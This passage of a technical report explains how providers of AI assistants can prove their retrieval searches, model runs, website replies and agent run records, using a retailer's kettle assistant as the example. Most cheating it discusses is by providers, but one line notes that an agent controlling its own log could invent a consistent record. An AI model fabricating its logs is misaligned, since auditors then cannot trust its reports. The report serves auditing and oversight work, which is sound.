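| Question set | Passages in the index | F1 with Atlas | Proving time of VeriRAG |
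|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | about 20,000 | 73.6 | 6.6 s |
| TriviaQA, validation | about 250,000 | 70.0 | 38.7 s |
| TriviaQA, training | about 2 million | 71.6 | 56.0 s |
| KILT | about 30 million | 45.6 | 96.2 s |

On SQuAD, this setting takes twice as long as VeriRAG but gives much better answers. VeriRAG's proving time grows with the collection, so Atlas is faster on the other three. Shortening the embeddings to 128 numbers cut Atlas's proving time to 4.3 seconds but lowered F1 by 3.5 to 6.1 points. A provider can therefore give up some answer quality for faster proofs, but this lowers quality for all customers, even if almost none of them ask for a proof.

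### Searching on trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment avoids nearly all of this computation, because the search runs as an ordinary program on a protected processor. In *Onyx*, Rathee, Watson and colleagues (2026) built such a system for indexes too large to keep in memory. On one virtual processor core, it searched a 64 GB index in 12 milliseconds, answered 70 queries a second and found 90% of the true ten nearest neighbours. They estimate that one dollar pays for over 8 million queries.

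At 70 queries a second, each search takes about 14 milliseconds of processor time. Atlas needed 18.6 seconds on one thread in the comparison with zkRAG, about 1,300 times as much, though the indexes and settings differed, so the ratio is rough. If the retailer produced Atlas's proofs only when customers challenged an answer, and they challenged one in 10,000, the proofs might well need less computation overall than the searches.

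Most of the work in Onyx goes into privacy. Its index is on an ordinary disk, so the company running the server can see which parts of the disk the program reads, even if the data are encrypted. Rathee and colleagues cite an attack on encrypted search that used such patterns and about ten known queries to recover about 85% of queries. Onyx therefore moves each block to a new random place after reading it and mixes in reads of dummy blocks.

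The argument for trusted hardware is that it is faster than cryptography alone. Rathee and colleagues note that companies expect a search to take less than 20 milliseconds, while Compass, a private search system that uses only cryptography, takes over a second.

The drawback of this approach is that the customer has to rely on several assumptions. Rathee and colleagues assume that the processor works correctly and the program has no security flaws. They exclude physical attacks, attacks on the attestation, and leaks through timing or shared caches. They also rely on a separate mechanism to stop someone from restoring an old copy of the index. These assumptions are reasonable for a retailer that rents a server and wants to protect its data from the cloud company, but weaker for a customer who distrusts the retailer, because a retailer that owns the server has the physical access needed for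 some of the excluded attacks.

*O2N2* (2026) covers a situation closer to the customer's, where the server's owner also owns the documents and offers private search to many clients. The design hides which parts of the protected memory the search reads, but the clients must still trust the processor.

### Private search across two servers

Atlas proves that the search was correct but lets the provider see the question's embedding. This matters little when the question is about a leaking kettle, but it could matter a great deal when it is about an illness. VeriANN, by Hui and colleagues, hides both the question and the index and lets the client check the result, but it needs two servers whose operators don't collude.

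The client has to fetch items without revealing which ones. In a simplified version, the client fetches item 3 of 4 using two servers. It sends one server the random list 1, 4 and the other the list 1, 3, 4. Each server adds up the items on its list, and the difference between the totals is item 3. Each list looks random on its own, so neither server can tell which item the client fetched. VeriANN uses a method that compresses such lists.

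Its index sorts embeddings into buckets by locality-sensitive hashing, which tends to put similar embeddings in the same bucket. The system repeats this with different hash functions and counts how often each document shares a bucket with the question. If the warranty terms share 15 of 20 buckets with the question and the delivery charges share 4, the warranty terms rank higher. The servers don't calculate distances, which would be slow on hidden data.

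The servers count and rank together on encrypted values, using a method that detects cheating. The client then needs only one hash to check the result against the published Merkle root. Hui and colleagues report times on the order of seconds for collections with millions of items.

VeriANN protects more information than Atlas, but the retailer has to find two independent operators, and the customer has to believe they are. Atlas doesn't require that trust, and anyone can check its proofs later. Atlas seems the better choice for a dispute about a warranty. There is more reason to use two servers or trusted hardware when searching medical or legal documents.

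### What a search proof leaves out

Like a commitment, even a perfect search proof doesn't show that the index was well built or that the documents are true. It also doesn't show that the question's embedding was right or that the model received the results, but the provider can show both with other evidence.

The embedding is easier to check. The retailer could search with the embedding of a question about delivery charges instead of the customer's question, and still give a valid proof of that search. If the retailer publishes the embedding model, the customer can embed her own question and compare the result with the embedding used in the search. If the model is secret, the retailer needs a proof of inference, which shows that a committed model produced a particular output from a particular input. Embedding models are usually much smaller than the language model that writes the answer,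 so this proof should take relatively little computation.

VERIF ties its proof to the passages that the search passes on, but the retailer could still run the language model on different ones. Closing this last gap requires a proof of the model's inference too, and both proofs have to refer to the same text, for example through a shared hash.

Proofs of inference have become much faster, but they still take far more computation than the answers they cover. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), an older system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. The paper's own method takes milliseconds but checks only a sample of the values inside the model, so its guarantee is weaker.

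*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved a run of a 32-billion-parameter model on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, at a cost of 6.4 cents. Proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as running the same model. If an auditor challenged 300 answers of this length, the proofs would cost about $19 and take less than eight hours.

Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens is 135 MiB. It doesn't hide the model's weights, so it suits auditors of open models. The provider also has to serve a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. In one test, this version's most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions, so an answer from the original model might have no valid proof.

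FlashProve, which Anthropic presented in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), hides the weights. Solberg describes tests on a model that uses about 16 billion of its 400.7 billion parameters for each token. Each proof covered 1,024 tokens, enough for a question and three passages as long as those in Avramov and colleagues' tests. By default, each proof checks only one token of the answer. Song puts the proving time per graphics processor at about 71 to 93 times the time an ordinary eight-processor server takes to read the same input.

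Song's own design lets the provider run its usual model, but its guarantee is looser. It checks random samples of the computation, and by default a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth means each proof takes about 6.6 times as much work. Even with the default limit, a proof for a 0.6-billion-parameter model took 450 seconds.

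## How can anyone prove what a website or tool replied?

A search proof refers to a snapshot the provider published. The kettle manufacturer's website, where the retailer's assistant found the recall notice, has no such snapshot. If the manufacturer removes the notice and later denies that it offered refunds, the retailer has only its own saved copy, which it could have forged.

The retailer's server fetched the notice over an encrypted connection, so the retailer can be sure the page was genuine, but it can't prove this to anyone else.

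### How a client can forge its own session

Websites and their visitors encrypt their exchanges with TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol behind "https" addresses. The website signs the opening of a connection, after which both sides hold the same session keys. Each message then carries a tag, a check value calculated from the message and the key. A correct tag means that the message comes from someone who holds the key. If the retailer's server receives a correctly tagged message that it didn't write, the message must come from the website, the only other holder of the key.

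Suppose the website's whole reply is the refund for a recalled kettle, £35. The key is a pair of numbers (*a*, *b*), and the tag for a message *m* is the remainder when *am* + *b* is divided by 97. With the key (23, 40), the website calculates 23 × 35 + 40 = 845 and sends the remainder, 69, as the tag.

The retailer would rather refund £30. It holds the same key, so it calculates 690 + 40 = 730, which leaves a remainder of 51, and saves the number 30 with the tag 51. If the customer later receives this record and the key, she can confirm that the tag is correct but can't tell which side calculated it. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) compares such a record to a screenshot.

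Someone other than the prover has to take part while the session is running, because a zero-knowledge proof made afterwards could be a correct proof about a forged record.

### A notary that holds part of the key

Dan Smidt proposed such a witness on a bitcoin forum in 2013, so that people could prove they had made a bank transfer. His idea grew into the project TLSNotary. According to the project's own history, its first version depended on details of old TLS versions and stopped working when websites moved to TLS 1.2. *DECO* (Zhang, Maram and colleagues, 2019) presented a protocol for newer versions, and TLSNotary's developers later rebuilt their own protocol with support from the Ethereum Foundation.

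In these designs, the retailer and a notary act together as a single visitor to the website. Each chooses a secret number, and so does the website. Suppose everyone starts from the public number 5:

1. The website's secret is 3, and it sends 3 × 5 = 15.
2. The retailer's secret is 4 and the notary's is 6. The retailer sends the website the sum 4 × 5 + 6 × 5 = 50.
3. The website calculates 3 × 50 = 150.
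4. The retailer calculates 4 × 15 = 60 and the notary calculates 6 × 15 = 90. Their shares add up to the website's 150, but neither of them knows the total.

With ordinary numbers, anyone could divide 15 by 5 to find the website's secret. TLS instead uses points on an elliptic curve, where nobody knows a practical way to reverse the multiplication. The retailer and the notary then turn their shares into shares of the session key using secure two-party computation, which lets them calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs.

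Suppose the retailer has (9, 31) and the notary has (14, 9), which add up to the website's key (23, 40). The website sends 35 with the tag 69. Even if the retailer can read both 35 and 69, it can't calculate the tag for 30, because all 97 possible tags are equally likely given what it knows. Real tags are long enough to make guessing hopeless.

The retailer now gives the notary the encrypted reply. The notary then reveals its share of the key, which lets the retailer check the tag. If the notary revealed its share first, the retailer could forge the reply as before. With AES-GCM, a common way of encrypting TLS messages, the retailer must also commit to its own share before it sees the notary's, because someone who knows the key can find a second key that turns the same encrypted reply into a different text with a valid tag.

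Finally, the notary signs a commitment to the exchange. The retailer can later give the customer the page, the signature and the website's certificate. TLSNotary's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the notary learns the time of the session and the length of the messages, but not their content or which website the retailer visited.

The customer has to trust that the notary and the retailer didn't collude to fake the session. A regulator who took part in the session wouldn't need to trust anyone else, but she can't be present whenever the assistant opens a web page. She could require signatures from several independent notaries, though the retailer would probably need a separate session with each, and the page might change between sessions.

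Someone also has to run the notary. TLSNotary used to offer a public one but has shut it down, according to its page *Notary Server (Deprecated)*. A retailer couldn't prove anything to its customers by running its own notary.

### Misleading excerpts

TLSNotary and DECO let the retailer reveal only part of a reply, for instance to hide an account number. Zhang, Maram and colleagues point out that this allows a new kind of cheating. A bank customer could send the bank a message containing the words "balance: $5000", open the page that lists his messages, and reveal only those words, which the bank's website did send.

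In the same way, the retailer could post a comment under the recall notice that reads "This recall has ended" and show the customer only that line. DECO can prevent this by proving where an excerpt appears in the page's structure. For a public page, requiring the whole reply is simpler.

### Costs and faster versions

A notary that shares the key works without any changes to the website, but the joint computation uses a lot of data. TLSNotary estimated that an upgrade planned for 2025 would need about 25 MB of upload per session, plus 10 MB for each kilobyte sent and 40 kB for each kilobyte received. A 1 kB request for a 100 kB recall page would therefore take about 39 MB. Sending a language model a 20 kB prompt would take about 225 MB. This matters for agents because they repeatedly send long prompts.

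TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) describes a lighter design where the notary forwards the encrypted traffic between the retailer and the website and keeps a copy. The retailer holds the whole session key, but it can't replace the reply because the notary already has an encrypted copy. Afterwards, the retailer proves in zero knowledge that its key belongs to this session and that the key decrypts the recorded reply to the text the retailer shows.

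This takes less than two seconds, according to TLSNotary's *Where does your trust live?* (2026). But a retailer that managed to divert the notary's connection to its own server could forge the reply, so the customer also has to trust the network between the notary and the website. The website sees the notary's address instead of the retailer's, and many sites block data-centre addresses.

TLSNotary supports only TLS 1.2, so it can't notarise a website that requires TLS 1.3 or later. PSE, the Ethereum Foundation team behind the project, lists full TLS 1.3 support as paused on the roadmap in *TLSNotary*. Zhang, Maram and colleagues outline how DECO could work with TLS 1.3, but they describe it and measure its speed mainly on TLS 1.2.

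People mostly use these proofs for payments and cryptocurrency. *Deploying TLS Oracles Using Interactive ZK* (Xie, 2025) reports 360,000 successful proofs and 540,000 browser extension users for Primus Labs, a company that offers both designs. TLSNotary has released a first beta version, and its developers say real applications already use it.

### A proxy inside trusted hardware

The retailer could instead let a program on protected hardware fetch the page. *Town Crier* (Zhang, Cecchetti and colleagues, 2016) does this for smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and can't open web pages themselves. Its server runs inside SGX, a trusted execution environment on Intel processors. The TLS session ends inside the protected program, so the machine's operator never holds the session keys and can't forge a reply.

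The website needs no changes, and the program can use any TLS version its software supports, because it connects like an ordinary visitor. The customer has to trust the chip maker and the program. An attestation contains a hash of the program, which shows only which program is running. To check that the program reports replies accurately, she or someone she trusts has to read its source code and confirm that the code produces the same hash.

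She also needs to know who has physical access to the machine. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, attestation doesn't show this, and in 2025 someone built hardware that exploits known weaknesses in such systems. A proxy in a large cloud company's data centre would therefore provide better evidence than one in the retailer's own server room.

Town Crier opened to the public on the Ethereum blockchain in 2017 (Hacking Distributed, 2017). A more recent example is Peer, a service for exchanging ordinary money for cryptocurrency. In 2026, Peer moved its payment checks from a forwarding notary to protected hardware at Amazon, which cut the time from about thirty seconds to less than one. TLSNotary objects that this exposes users' login credentials to the hardware. That is a serious concern for a bank account, but not for a public recall notice,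 which contains nothing private.

### Replies signed by the source

The manufacturer could make all of this unnecessary by signing its website's replies. HTTP Message Signatures, a standard the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2024 as RFC 9421, defines how to do this. The website lists the parts of the reply that the signature covers, such as the status code, the time and a hash of the page. It writes them out in a fixed form and signs the result with its private key. Anyone with the public key can check the reply, even years later.

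The signature can also cover parts of the request, which stops the retailer from passing off a reply about a different kettle as the answer to this request. The signature works with any TLS version because it is part of the message. The standard also allows tags made with a shared key, but these would have the same weakness as TLS. The website therefore has to sign with a private key.

The customer then needs to trust only the manufacturer and its handling of the key, but the manufacturer has to change its software. Zhang, Maram and colleagues add that a website could choose which data to sign. The manufacturer might sign its product pages but not its recall notices. Companies often use the standard to sign their bots' requests instead of website replies, so that websites can recognise the bots.

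*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a similar scheme for the tools that agents call. Each tool's operator signs a receipt containing hashes of the query and the reply, encrypts it for the agent's owner and publishes it in a public log. A receipt is 467 bytes and takes about half a millisecond to create. But Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero, because operators have no reason to issue receipts.

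| Method | Whom the customer has to trust, besides the website | What changes for the website | TLS versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notary that shares the key | The notary | Nothing | 1.2 in TLSNotary |
| Notary that forwards traffic | The notary and the network behind it | It sees the notary's address | 1.2 in TLSNotary |
| Proxy in trusted hardware | The chip maker, the program and whoever has the machine | It sees the proxy's address | Any that the program supports |
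| Signed replies | Nobody | It has to sign | Any |

### Proofs for every step of an agent

The assistant's final answer depends on several replies, including the model's own if the retailer rents the model from another company. VET (Verifiable Execution Traces), a framework that Grigor and colleagues published in December 2025, attaches a proof to each reply. In VET, an agent consists of a language model, called the core, and a set of tools.

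The provider first publishes an identity document that lists the agent's model and tools and how to check each one's proofs, for instance with a particular notary's public key. The document also contains hashes of the small programs that turn a query into a web request and extract the text from the reply. A hash of the whole document serves as the agent's identity.

To check an answer, the customer's software verifies the proof for each step and confirms that the step's output matches the next step's input. For example, the recall notice in the tool's proof must be the same text that the model received. Otherwise, the retailer could combine a genuine recall notice with a genuine model reply to a different page.

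Grigor and colleagues prove that this combination is sound if the proof for every component is sound. A false answer that passes both checks must contain at least one forged proof. If an attacker can forge any single proof with a probability of at most ε, a run with 30 proofs is at risk with a probability of at most 30ε, which is still negligible. The theorem covers only attackers that every component withstands:

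Adv_agent = Adv_core ∩ Adv_tool 1 ∩ Adv_tool 2 ∩ …

Each Adv is the set of attackers against which a proof is secure. Adding a tool cannot enlarge the agent's set, and a tool with weak proofs shrinks it for every answer that depends on that tool.

Grigor and colleagues measured how much proofs delay calls to commercial language models. This table gives the seconds per call for four of the five models they tested.

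| Model | Direct call | Hardware proxy | Notary, first message | Notary, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 | 4.68 | 5.34 | 8.86 |
| GPT-4o | 2.18 | 2.29 | 3.30 | 7.30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 | 1.97 | 2.46 | 6.61 |
| Ministral 3B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 5.94 |

They say a call through the notary typically takes less than three times as long as a direct call. This holds for the first message, which took 1.2 to 1.8 times as long. By the 32nd message, four of the five models took more than three times as long, and Ministral 3B took almost eight times as long. Each request repeats the whole conversation, so the notarised exchange keeps growing. The comparison slightly overstates the notary's overhead, because the direct call contained only one short message.

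The notary added between four and just over five seconds to the 32nd message, whichever model wrote the reply. The delay is therefore proportionally largest for fast models, and it would hardly matter for an agent that works on a task for several minutes. Summarising the older part of a conversation would reduce the delay.

Grigor and colleagues also built a trading agent, VeriTrade. It fetches cryptocurrency prices and betting odds through a hardware proxy because this data is public. Claude Haiku 4.5 decides what to trade, and a notary certifies the calls to the model because they contain a secret access key and possibly private prompts. A decision took 5.8 seconds on average with the notary, compared with 4.2 when the model's calls also went through the proxy. The agent publishes its proofs with each trade, so anyone can check that the trade came from the declared model and tools.

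The guarantee assumes that every outside service behaves as specified and doesn't collude with the company that hosts the agent. If a price feed reports a wrong price, VeriTrade will trade on it and still produce a valid proof. The host can also delay or suppress outputs, because the guarantee covers only those it eventually delivers.

### Choosing among valid proofs

In VET, an output is authentic if some valid run of the agent leads to it. A dishonest provider can therefore make many valid runs and suppress every output except the one it prefers.

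Suppose the retailer promises to match lower prices. A customer who paid £40 for her kettle asks for a refund of the difference between that and a competitor's price. The competitor is testing two prices, so its website randomly shows £34 on 90% of visits and £39 on the rest. An honest retailer fetches the page once, so the expected refund is 0.9 × £6 + 0.1 × £1 = £5.50.

A dishonest retailer fetches the page 20 times and gets 20 valid proofs. The chance that at least one shows £39 is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If one does, the retailer gives the assistant only that page. This strategy lowers the expected refund to about £1.60, even though the notary and the competitor are honest, the model calculates the refund correctly, and every proof passes.

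The retailer can do the same with web searches, since AI search products cite different sources each time. It can also ask the model the same question 20 times and keep the answer it likes best. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs don't prevent this, and that a host could present an old proof as new.

Numbering the requests helps if the retailer doesn't do it. The notary could include a serial number in each signature. If the retailer then showed the customer session 17, she could ask about the first 16. But those sessions might have been for other customers, and a notary that can't see which websites the retailer visits couldn't tell her. Giving each claim its own counter and accepting only number 1 would work better. The agent's identity document should also name a single notary and account, so that the retailer can't start a new count elsewhere.

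A log of all calls would let the customer see the other 19 prices. Figuera warns that a log with 20 matching receipts might return only ten, and those ten would pass every check. The customer can avoid this by downloading the whole log and searching it herself, or the retailer can send its receipts to several independent logs.

Even a complete log omits calls the retailer made without a notary. If the competitor changed its price during the day instead of at random, the retailer could watch the page in an ordinary browser and start the notarised session when the price was high.

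To prevent this, the retailer can commit to the query before it knows the reply. For example, it could publish a rule that the assistant fetches the competitor's page once, within a minute of each claim, through a named notary. In DECO, the party that checks the proof supplies a template for the query, and the retailer must prove that its request fits it. If the template includes a random number chosen by the customer, the retailer can't reuse an old proof.

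The rule also has to cover failed connections. Otherwise, the retailer could read the price of £34, break off the session before the notary signs, and blame the network. Suppose the rule allows one retry, and after a second failure the retailer has to accept the price the customer reported. The retailer then gets at most two chances to see £39, and its probability of success falls from 88% to 19%.

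### One server, one visitor, one moment

With such a rule in place, a proof establishes that a particular server sent this text to one client at about the stated time, but the text may have originated elsewhere. If the assistant reads the recall notice through a search company's service, a notary can confirm only what the search company sent. *TrustedARI* (2026) examines agents that reach other services through such intermediaries and concludes that existing TLS proofs suit them poorly, because the proofs would either reveal the agent's private data to the intermediary or require a great deal of computation. If a tool runs on the retailer's own computer, a notarised session would prove only what the retailer sent to itself.

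The time in a transcript comes from the notary's clock. A thief who stole the notary's signing key could create transcripts with any date, including dates before the theft. Figuera addresses the same problem with receipts by relying on the time when a public log recorded them, which the thief can't change. A notary could likewise log a hash of every transcript as soon as it signs it.

None of these methods tests whether the text is true. Zhang, Maram and colleagues assume that the website is honest and treat its reply as correct. If the manufacturer's recall lists the wrong model number, the retailer can still prove that it received that number.

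These proofs also don't show what other visitors saw. If the manufacturer shows the recall only to British visitors, as in the earlier example, the retailer's server in Ireland can obtain a proof of the page without the recall, while the customer in Leeds can obtain an equally valid proof for the same address that includes it.

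## What record of a run must be kept, and who can keep it?

A notarised transcript can prove that the manufacturer's website sent the recall notice, but the assistant may have given the model only part of the notice. To explain an answer months later, the retailer needs a run record, which contains all the run's prompts, queries, replies and outputs. The retailer has to save this record during the run, because the web page may be different an hour later.

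Courts already use records of chatbot conversations. Xing and colleagues describe three American cases, including *Raine v. OpenAI*, in which the plaintiffs submitted complete conversations as evidence of a defective product. They point out that trust in these records depended on seized devices, admissions, or the assumption that the company hadn't changed its logs.

### What the record has to contain

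Suppose the assistant offers the customer a repair on Wednesday, although the recall notice is already online. An auditor wants to know why.

| Part of the record | Explanation she can't check without it |
|---|---|
| Model, instructions and settings | The retailer had switched to a cheaper model |
| Tool definitions and versions | An update had changed what the search tool does |
| Exact queries, with settings such as location | The assistant searched for the wrong model number |
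| Raw replies | The website sent a page without the recall |
| Text placed in the model's input | The software cut off the important part |
| Times | The assistant read the page before the recall appeared |
| Failed calls | The manufacturer's website was down |
| Every output, including requests for tools | The model read the notice and ignored it |

The raw reply and the model's input can differ a lot. Suppose the notice has 9,000 characters, the list of recalled kettles is at the end, and the retailer's software keeps only the first 2,000 characters of each page. An auditor who sees only the raw page would blame the model for ignoring the list, but the model's input would show that the model never received it. If the software uses a second model to summarise pages, the record also needs that model's input and output.

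Some trimming is hard to avoid. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Web fetch tool* estimates that a 10 kB web page takes about 2,500 tokens. At that rate, 40 pages of 50 kB each take about 500,000 tokens. OpenAI limits its built-in web search to a context window of 128,000 tokens, so its model could read only about a quarter of this text at once.

Failed calls are easy to record wrongly. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a search that fails still returns the success code 200 and puts the error in the reply. A search that works but finds nothing returns an empty list. If the retailer logged only these codes, the auditor couldn't distinguish a broken search from one that found no recall.

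### Chained hashes

The retailer can make later edits detectable by using each hash as an input to the next. This example uses the toy hash from the Merkle tree, where the hash of (*a*, *b*) is the remainder when 10*a* + 7*b* + 3 is divided by 97. The chain starts from 0.

| Entry | Hash of the entry | Calculation | Chained hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 25 | 0 + 175 + 3 = 178 | 81 |
| Failed call | 40 | 810 + 280 + 3 = 1,093 | 26 |
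| Recall notice | 31 | 260 + 217 + 3 = 480 | 92 |
| Answer | 12 | 920 + 84 + 3 = 1,007 | 37 |

If the retailer later deletes the failed call, the last hash becomes 8 instead of 37. But this reveals the deletion only if someone else already has the 37, because the retailer can recalculate the whole chain after an edit. The retailer should therefore sign the last hash and send it to the customer with the answer.

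A Merkle tree over the same entries lets the retailer show the auditor one web page without revealing the rest of the run. For a run with 200 entries, the proof needs eight hashes. The retailer can also combine a day's runs in one tree and publish the root every evening. The daily root wouldn't replace the customer's hash, because a retailer that receives a complaint at noon could still rewrite the morning's record before publishing the root.

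### Edited and branched conversations

A chain suits a conversation that only moves forward, but many chatbots let users edit an earlier question or ask for a new answer. Suppose the customer writes that her kettle is 40 days old, and the assistant offers a repair. She then changes 40 to 20, and the assistant promises a refund. If the retailer replaced the old question with the new one, it would lose the record of the repair offer, but if it added the new question at the end, that question would look like one about a second kettle.

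When the customer edits her question, VCT, which Xing and colleagues presented in June 2026, keeps the old branch and starts a new one from the point just before that question. The customer can't present the refund as the answer to her original question, and the retailer can't claim that she wrote 20 days from the start. The last hash of each branch goes into a Merkle tree for the conversation, and the root of each conversation's tree goes into a tree for her account.

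Her devices also compare the account roots that she and the server have signed, to check whether the server has shown her phone and laptop different histories. When she deletes a conversation, VCT replaces its root with a hash of the old root, the time and a deletion marker. The server can then erase the text, but a record that she deleted something remains.

All this requires little computation or extra storage. An update took the prototype about 0.3 milliseconds in a nearly empty account and about 7 milliseconds in one with 100 conversations. The hashes and signatures added 0.9% to the storage for 21 kB of text.

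But VCT records too little for an agent. Each entry covers the question, the answer, the model's settings, any uploaded files and the time, but has no field for tool replies. If the server fails to answer, VCT doesn't record the question. The retailer could add to each entry the root of a Merkle tree over the tool replies, and could record failures as answers.

### A proposal for agent sessions

*AIVS* (Stone, 2026) proposes a file format for agent sessions that includes tool calls. The proposal is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force, not a standard, and it expires on 8 March 2027 unless Stone renews it.

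Each entry contains a tool's inputs, outputs and errors, but the chained hash doesn't cover them. It covers only the entry's number, the session, the type of action, the tool's name, the cost, the time and the previous hash. Stone designed it this way so that a company can remove passwords and shorten long replies without breaking the chain. As a result, the retailer could replace the recall notice with an empty page and the record would still pass the check.

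The retailer could avoid this by removing passwords first, hashing the full reply before shortening it, and putting that hash in the chain. Stone's smaller format for single pages similarly uses a signed hash of the page's content, in about 200 bytes.

Stone also concedes that an agent controlling its own log can invent a consistent record from the start. The draft recommends a separate logging process, possibly run by an outside company.

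### How much storage the text needs

A run that reads 40 pages of 50 kB each produces 2 MB of text, so a service with a million such runs a day would have to store 2 TB a day. Storing only a 32-byte hash of each page would take 40 × 32 = 1,280 bytes per run, or about 1.3 GB a day.

The retailer should keep the texts as well as the hashes, because a text can't be recovered from its hash. A copy from a web archive could replace a missing text only if it matched exactly, and a different advert on the page would be enough to change the hash.

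Keeping the text is cheap compared with searching. If storage costs two cents per gigabyte a month, keeping 2 MB for six months costs about $0.00024. Anthropic charges one cent for a single web search, about 40 times as much. The whole service would store about 360 TB at any time, for about $7,200 a month.

It could reduce this by storing each version of a page once, under its hash. If 20 runs read the same version on average, 2 TB a day shrinks to 100 GB.

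The same method saves storage when recording agents, whose input grows at every step. If an agent takes 40 steps and adds one 50 kB page each time, saving the full input at every step requires 50 kB × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 41 MB. The record can instead store each page once and, for each step, list the hashes of the pages in the input and note any trimming.

### What built-in search tools show

These sums apply only if the retailer has the text. If it uses a search tool that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google builds into its models, the search company fetches the pages and the retailer may never see them. This table is based on the companies' developer documentation from the second half of 2026, except for the page on Anthropic's fetch tool, which dates from June.

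| Tool | What the developer receives | Readable page text | Cached mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI web search | Usually the queries, all addresses consulted, citations | No field described | Yes |
| Anthropic web search | Queries, addresses, titles, page ages, encrypted content | Up to 150 characters per citation | None described |
| Anthropic web fetch | Address, retrieval time, page content | Full text, up to a set limit | Caches pages automatically |
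| Google Search grounding | Queries, search suggestions, cited links with titles | None described | None described |

Google's sample code prints a "cited text" for each link, but this is a sentence from the model's answer, not from the web page.

The retailer has to send Anthropic's encrypted content back unchanged to continue the conversation, so it has a reason to save that content. But the auditor would need Anthropic's help to read it. Even then, she might not learn what the model read, because newer versions of the tool let Claude write code that filters the results before the model reads them. The retailer can turn this filtering off.

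A page's address is a poor substitute for a copy of the text the model received. Classmethod's *Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information* describes a case in which Claude gave a limit of 101 rows and 10,000 characters for a Slack feature and linked to the correct page. The limits on the page were 201 rows and 20,000 characters. The most likely cause was an old copy in the fetch tool's cache, but an auditor who opened the link would have concluded that the model had misread the page. Later versions of the tool have a setting to bypass the cache.

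Caches can also make searches more stable. OpenAI's web search has a setting that uses only stored content, and OpenAI's Agents API has a similar mode. AWS says that web search for OpenAI models on Amazon's cloud uses a snapshot of the web by default. But a cached search doesn't give the retailer a copy of the pages, and OpenAI's documentation mentions no version number for the stored content. If the search company published a commitment to each version, the retailer could at least record which version the assistant had searched.

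For now, a retailer that wants a complete record should use a tool that returns the full text, or download the pages with its own program and pass them to the model.

### Contracts that restrict storage

Even text that the retailer receives may come with conditions. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) forbid developers to cache or analyse answers based on Google Search, except that they may store the text for up to two years, only for purposes such as showing customers their chat history. Developers also may not use the links to find pages for crawling, which seems to rule out a program that saves every cited page.

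The terms make an exception for storage that a law requires, but only for the minimum time necessary. Storing records for an internal audit that no law requires wouldn't qualify. Google keeps the prompts and answers for 30 days, so it may have no copy either by the time a customer complains.

These conditions can change. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2025) allowed chat histories to be kept for only six months and had no exception for legal duties. A retailer that promises its auditor access to old records should check that its contracts allow it to keep that promise.

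### Laws that require records and laws that require deletion

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. Article 19 requires suppliers to keep any logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 places a similar duty on organisations that use the systems. High-risk uses include hiring and credit decisions. An AI shop assistant that gives advice about kettles would normally fall outside these rules, so the retailer probably couldn't rely on them for Google's exception.

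As Stone notes, Article 19 doesn't prescribe a format for logs. The Act lists minimum contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. A bank that uses an agent to assess loans has to keep logs, but the Act doesn't specify whether they must include every web page the agent read. If the bank uses a built-in search tool, it may not control the page text.

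The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit. A company should check which date now applies to its system.

Under the General Data Protection Regulation, however, a company may keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires. The right to erasure has exceptions for legal duties and legal claims, but the possibility of a future complaint is a weak reason to keep every conversation for ten years. The AI Act's six-month minimum also does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise.

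As with a document index, the retailer can delete the text and keep its hash. It could delete most records after six months and keep those where a customer has complained. Run records need more care than an index because they contain customers' questions, and the assistant may copy personal details into a search query. Microsoft says its Data Protection Addendum doesn't apply to data that its web search tool sends to Bing, so the retailer should remove names and addresses from queries before sending them.

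Saving web pages also raises a copyright question, because it means copying them. Some countries allow copying for court proceedings, but that exception may not cover a company that saves millions of pages in case one becomes evidence.

### Who should keep the record

The retailer is the easiest choice to keep the record. It already has the text, and no other company sees the customers' questions. But the auditor then has to ask for evidence from the party she is checking. If the customer holds a signed hash of the record, the retailer can't change the record unnoticed, but it can still claim to have lost it. A contract can count a missing record against the retailer, just as it can a missing search proof.

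The customer could receive the record with her answer. The retailer could not change or delete her copy, and the signature would stop her from altering it undetected. However, the record may contain the retailer's confidential instructions, and she might delete it long before the kettle breaks. Customers' copies would also give an auditor a biased sample, since people with complaints are more likely to keep and submit theirs.

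An independent escrow company could store encrypted records that it can't read. The retailer would then need a way to share the key so that it can't block access by itself. Suppose the key is 20. The retailer chooses the line *y* = 20 + 7*x* and gives out the values at *x* = 1, 2 and 3:

| Holder | *x* | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | 1 | 27 |
| Escrow company | 2 | 34 |
| Retailer | 3 | 41 |

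The customer and the escrow company can subtract 27 from 34 to find the slope, 7, and then subtract 7 from 27 to recover the key. One share alone is consistent with every possible key. Real systems use this method, known as Shamir's secret sharing, with remainders and much larger numbers. The customer can now open her record without the retailer's help, but the retailer and the escrow company could also open it without her.

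The retailer might deposit meaningless data instead of the record. Whoever opened the deposit could detect this by comparing it with the customer's hash, but the real text might be gone by then. The auditor can discourage this by opening a few randomly chosen deposits soon after they arrive, though those customers lose some privacy.

Escrow doesn't stop the retailer from depositing an invented record either. For stronger evidence, the outside company could run the program that makes the assistant's tool calls and write the record itself, in line with Stone's recommendation, but it would then see every query and reply. A shop might accept that for questions about kettles, while a hospital would probably prefer to keep its own records and have a notary certify the most important replies.

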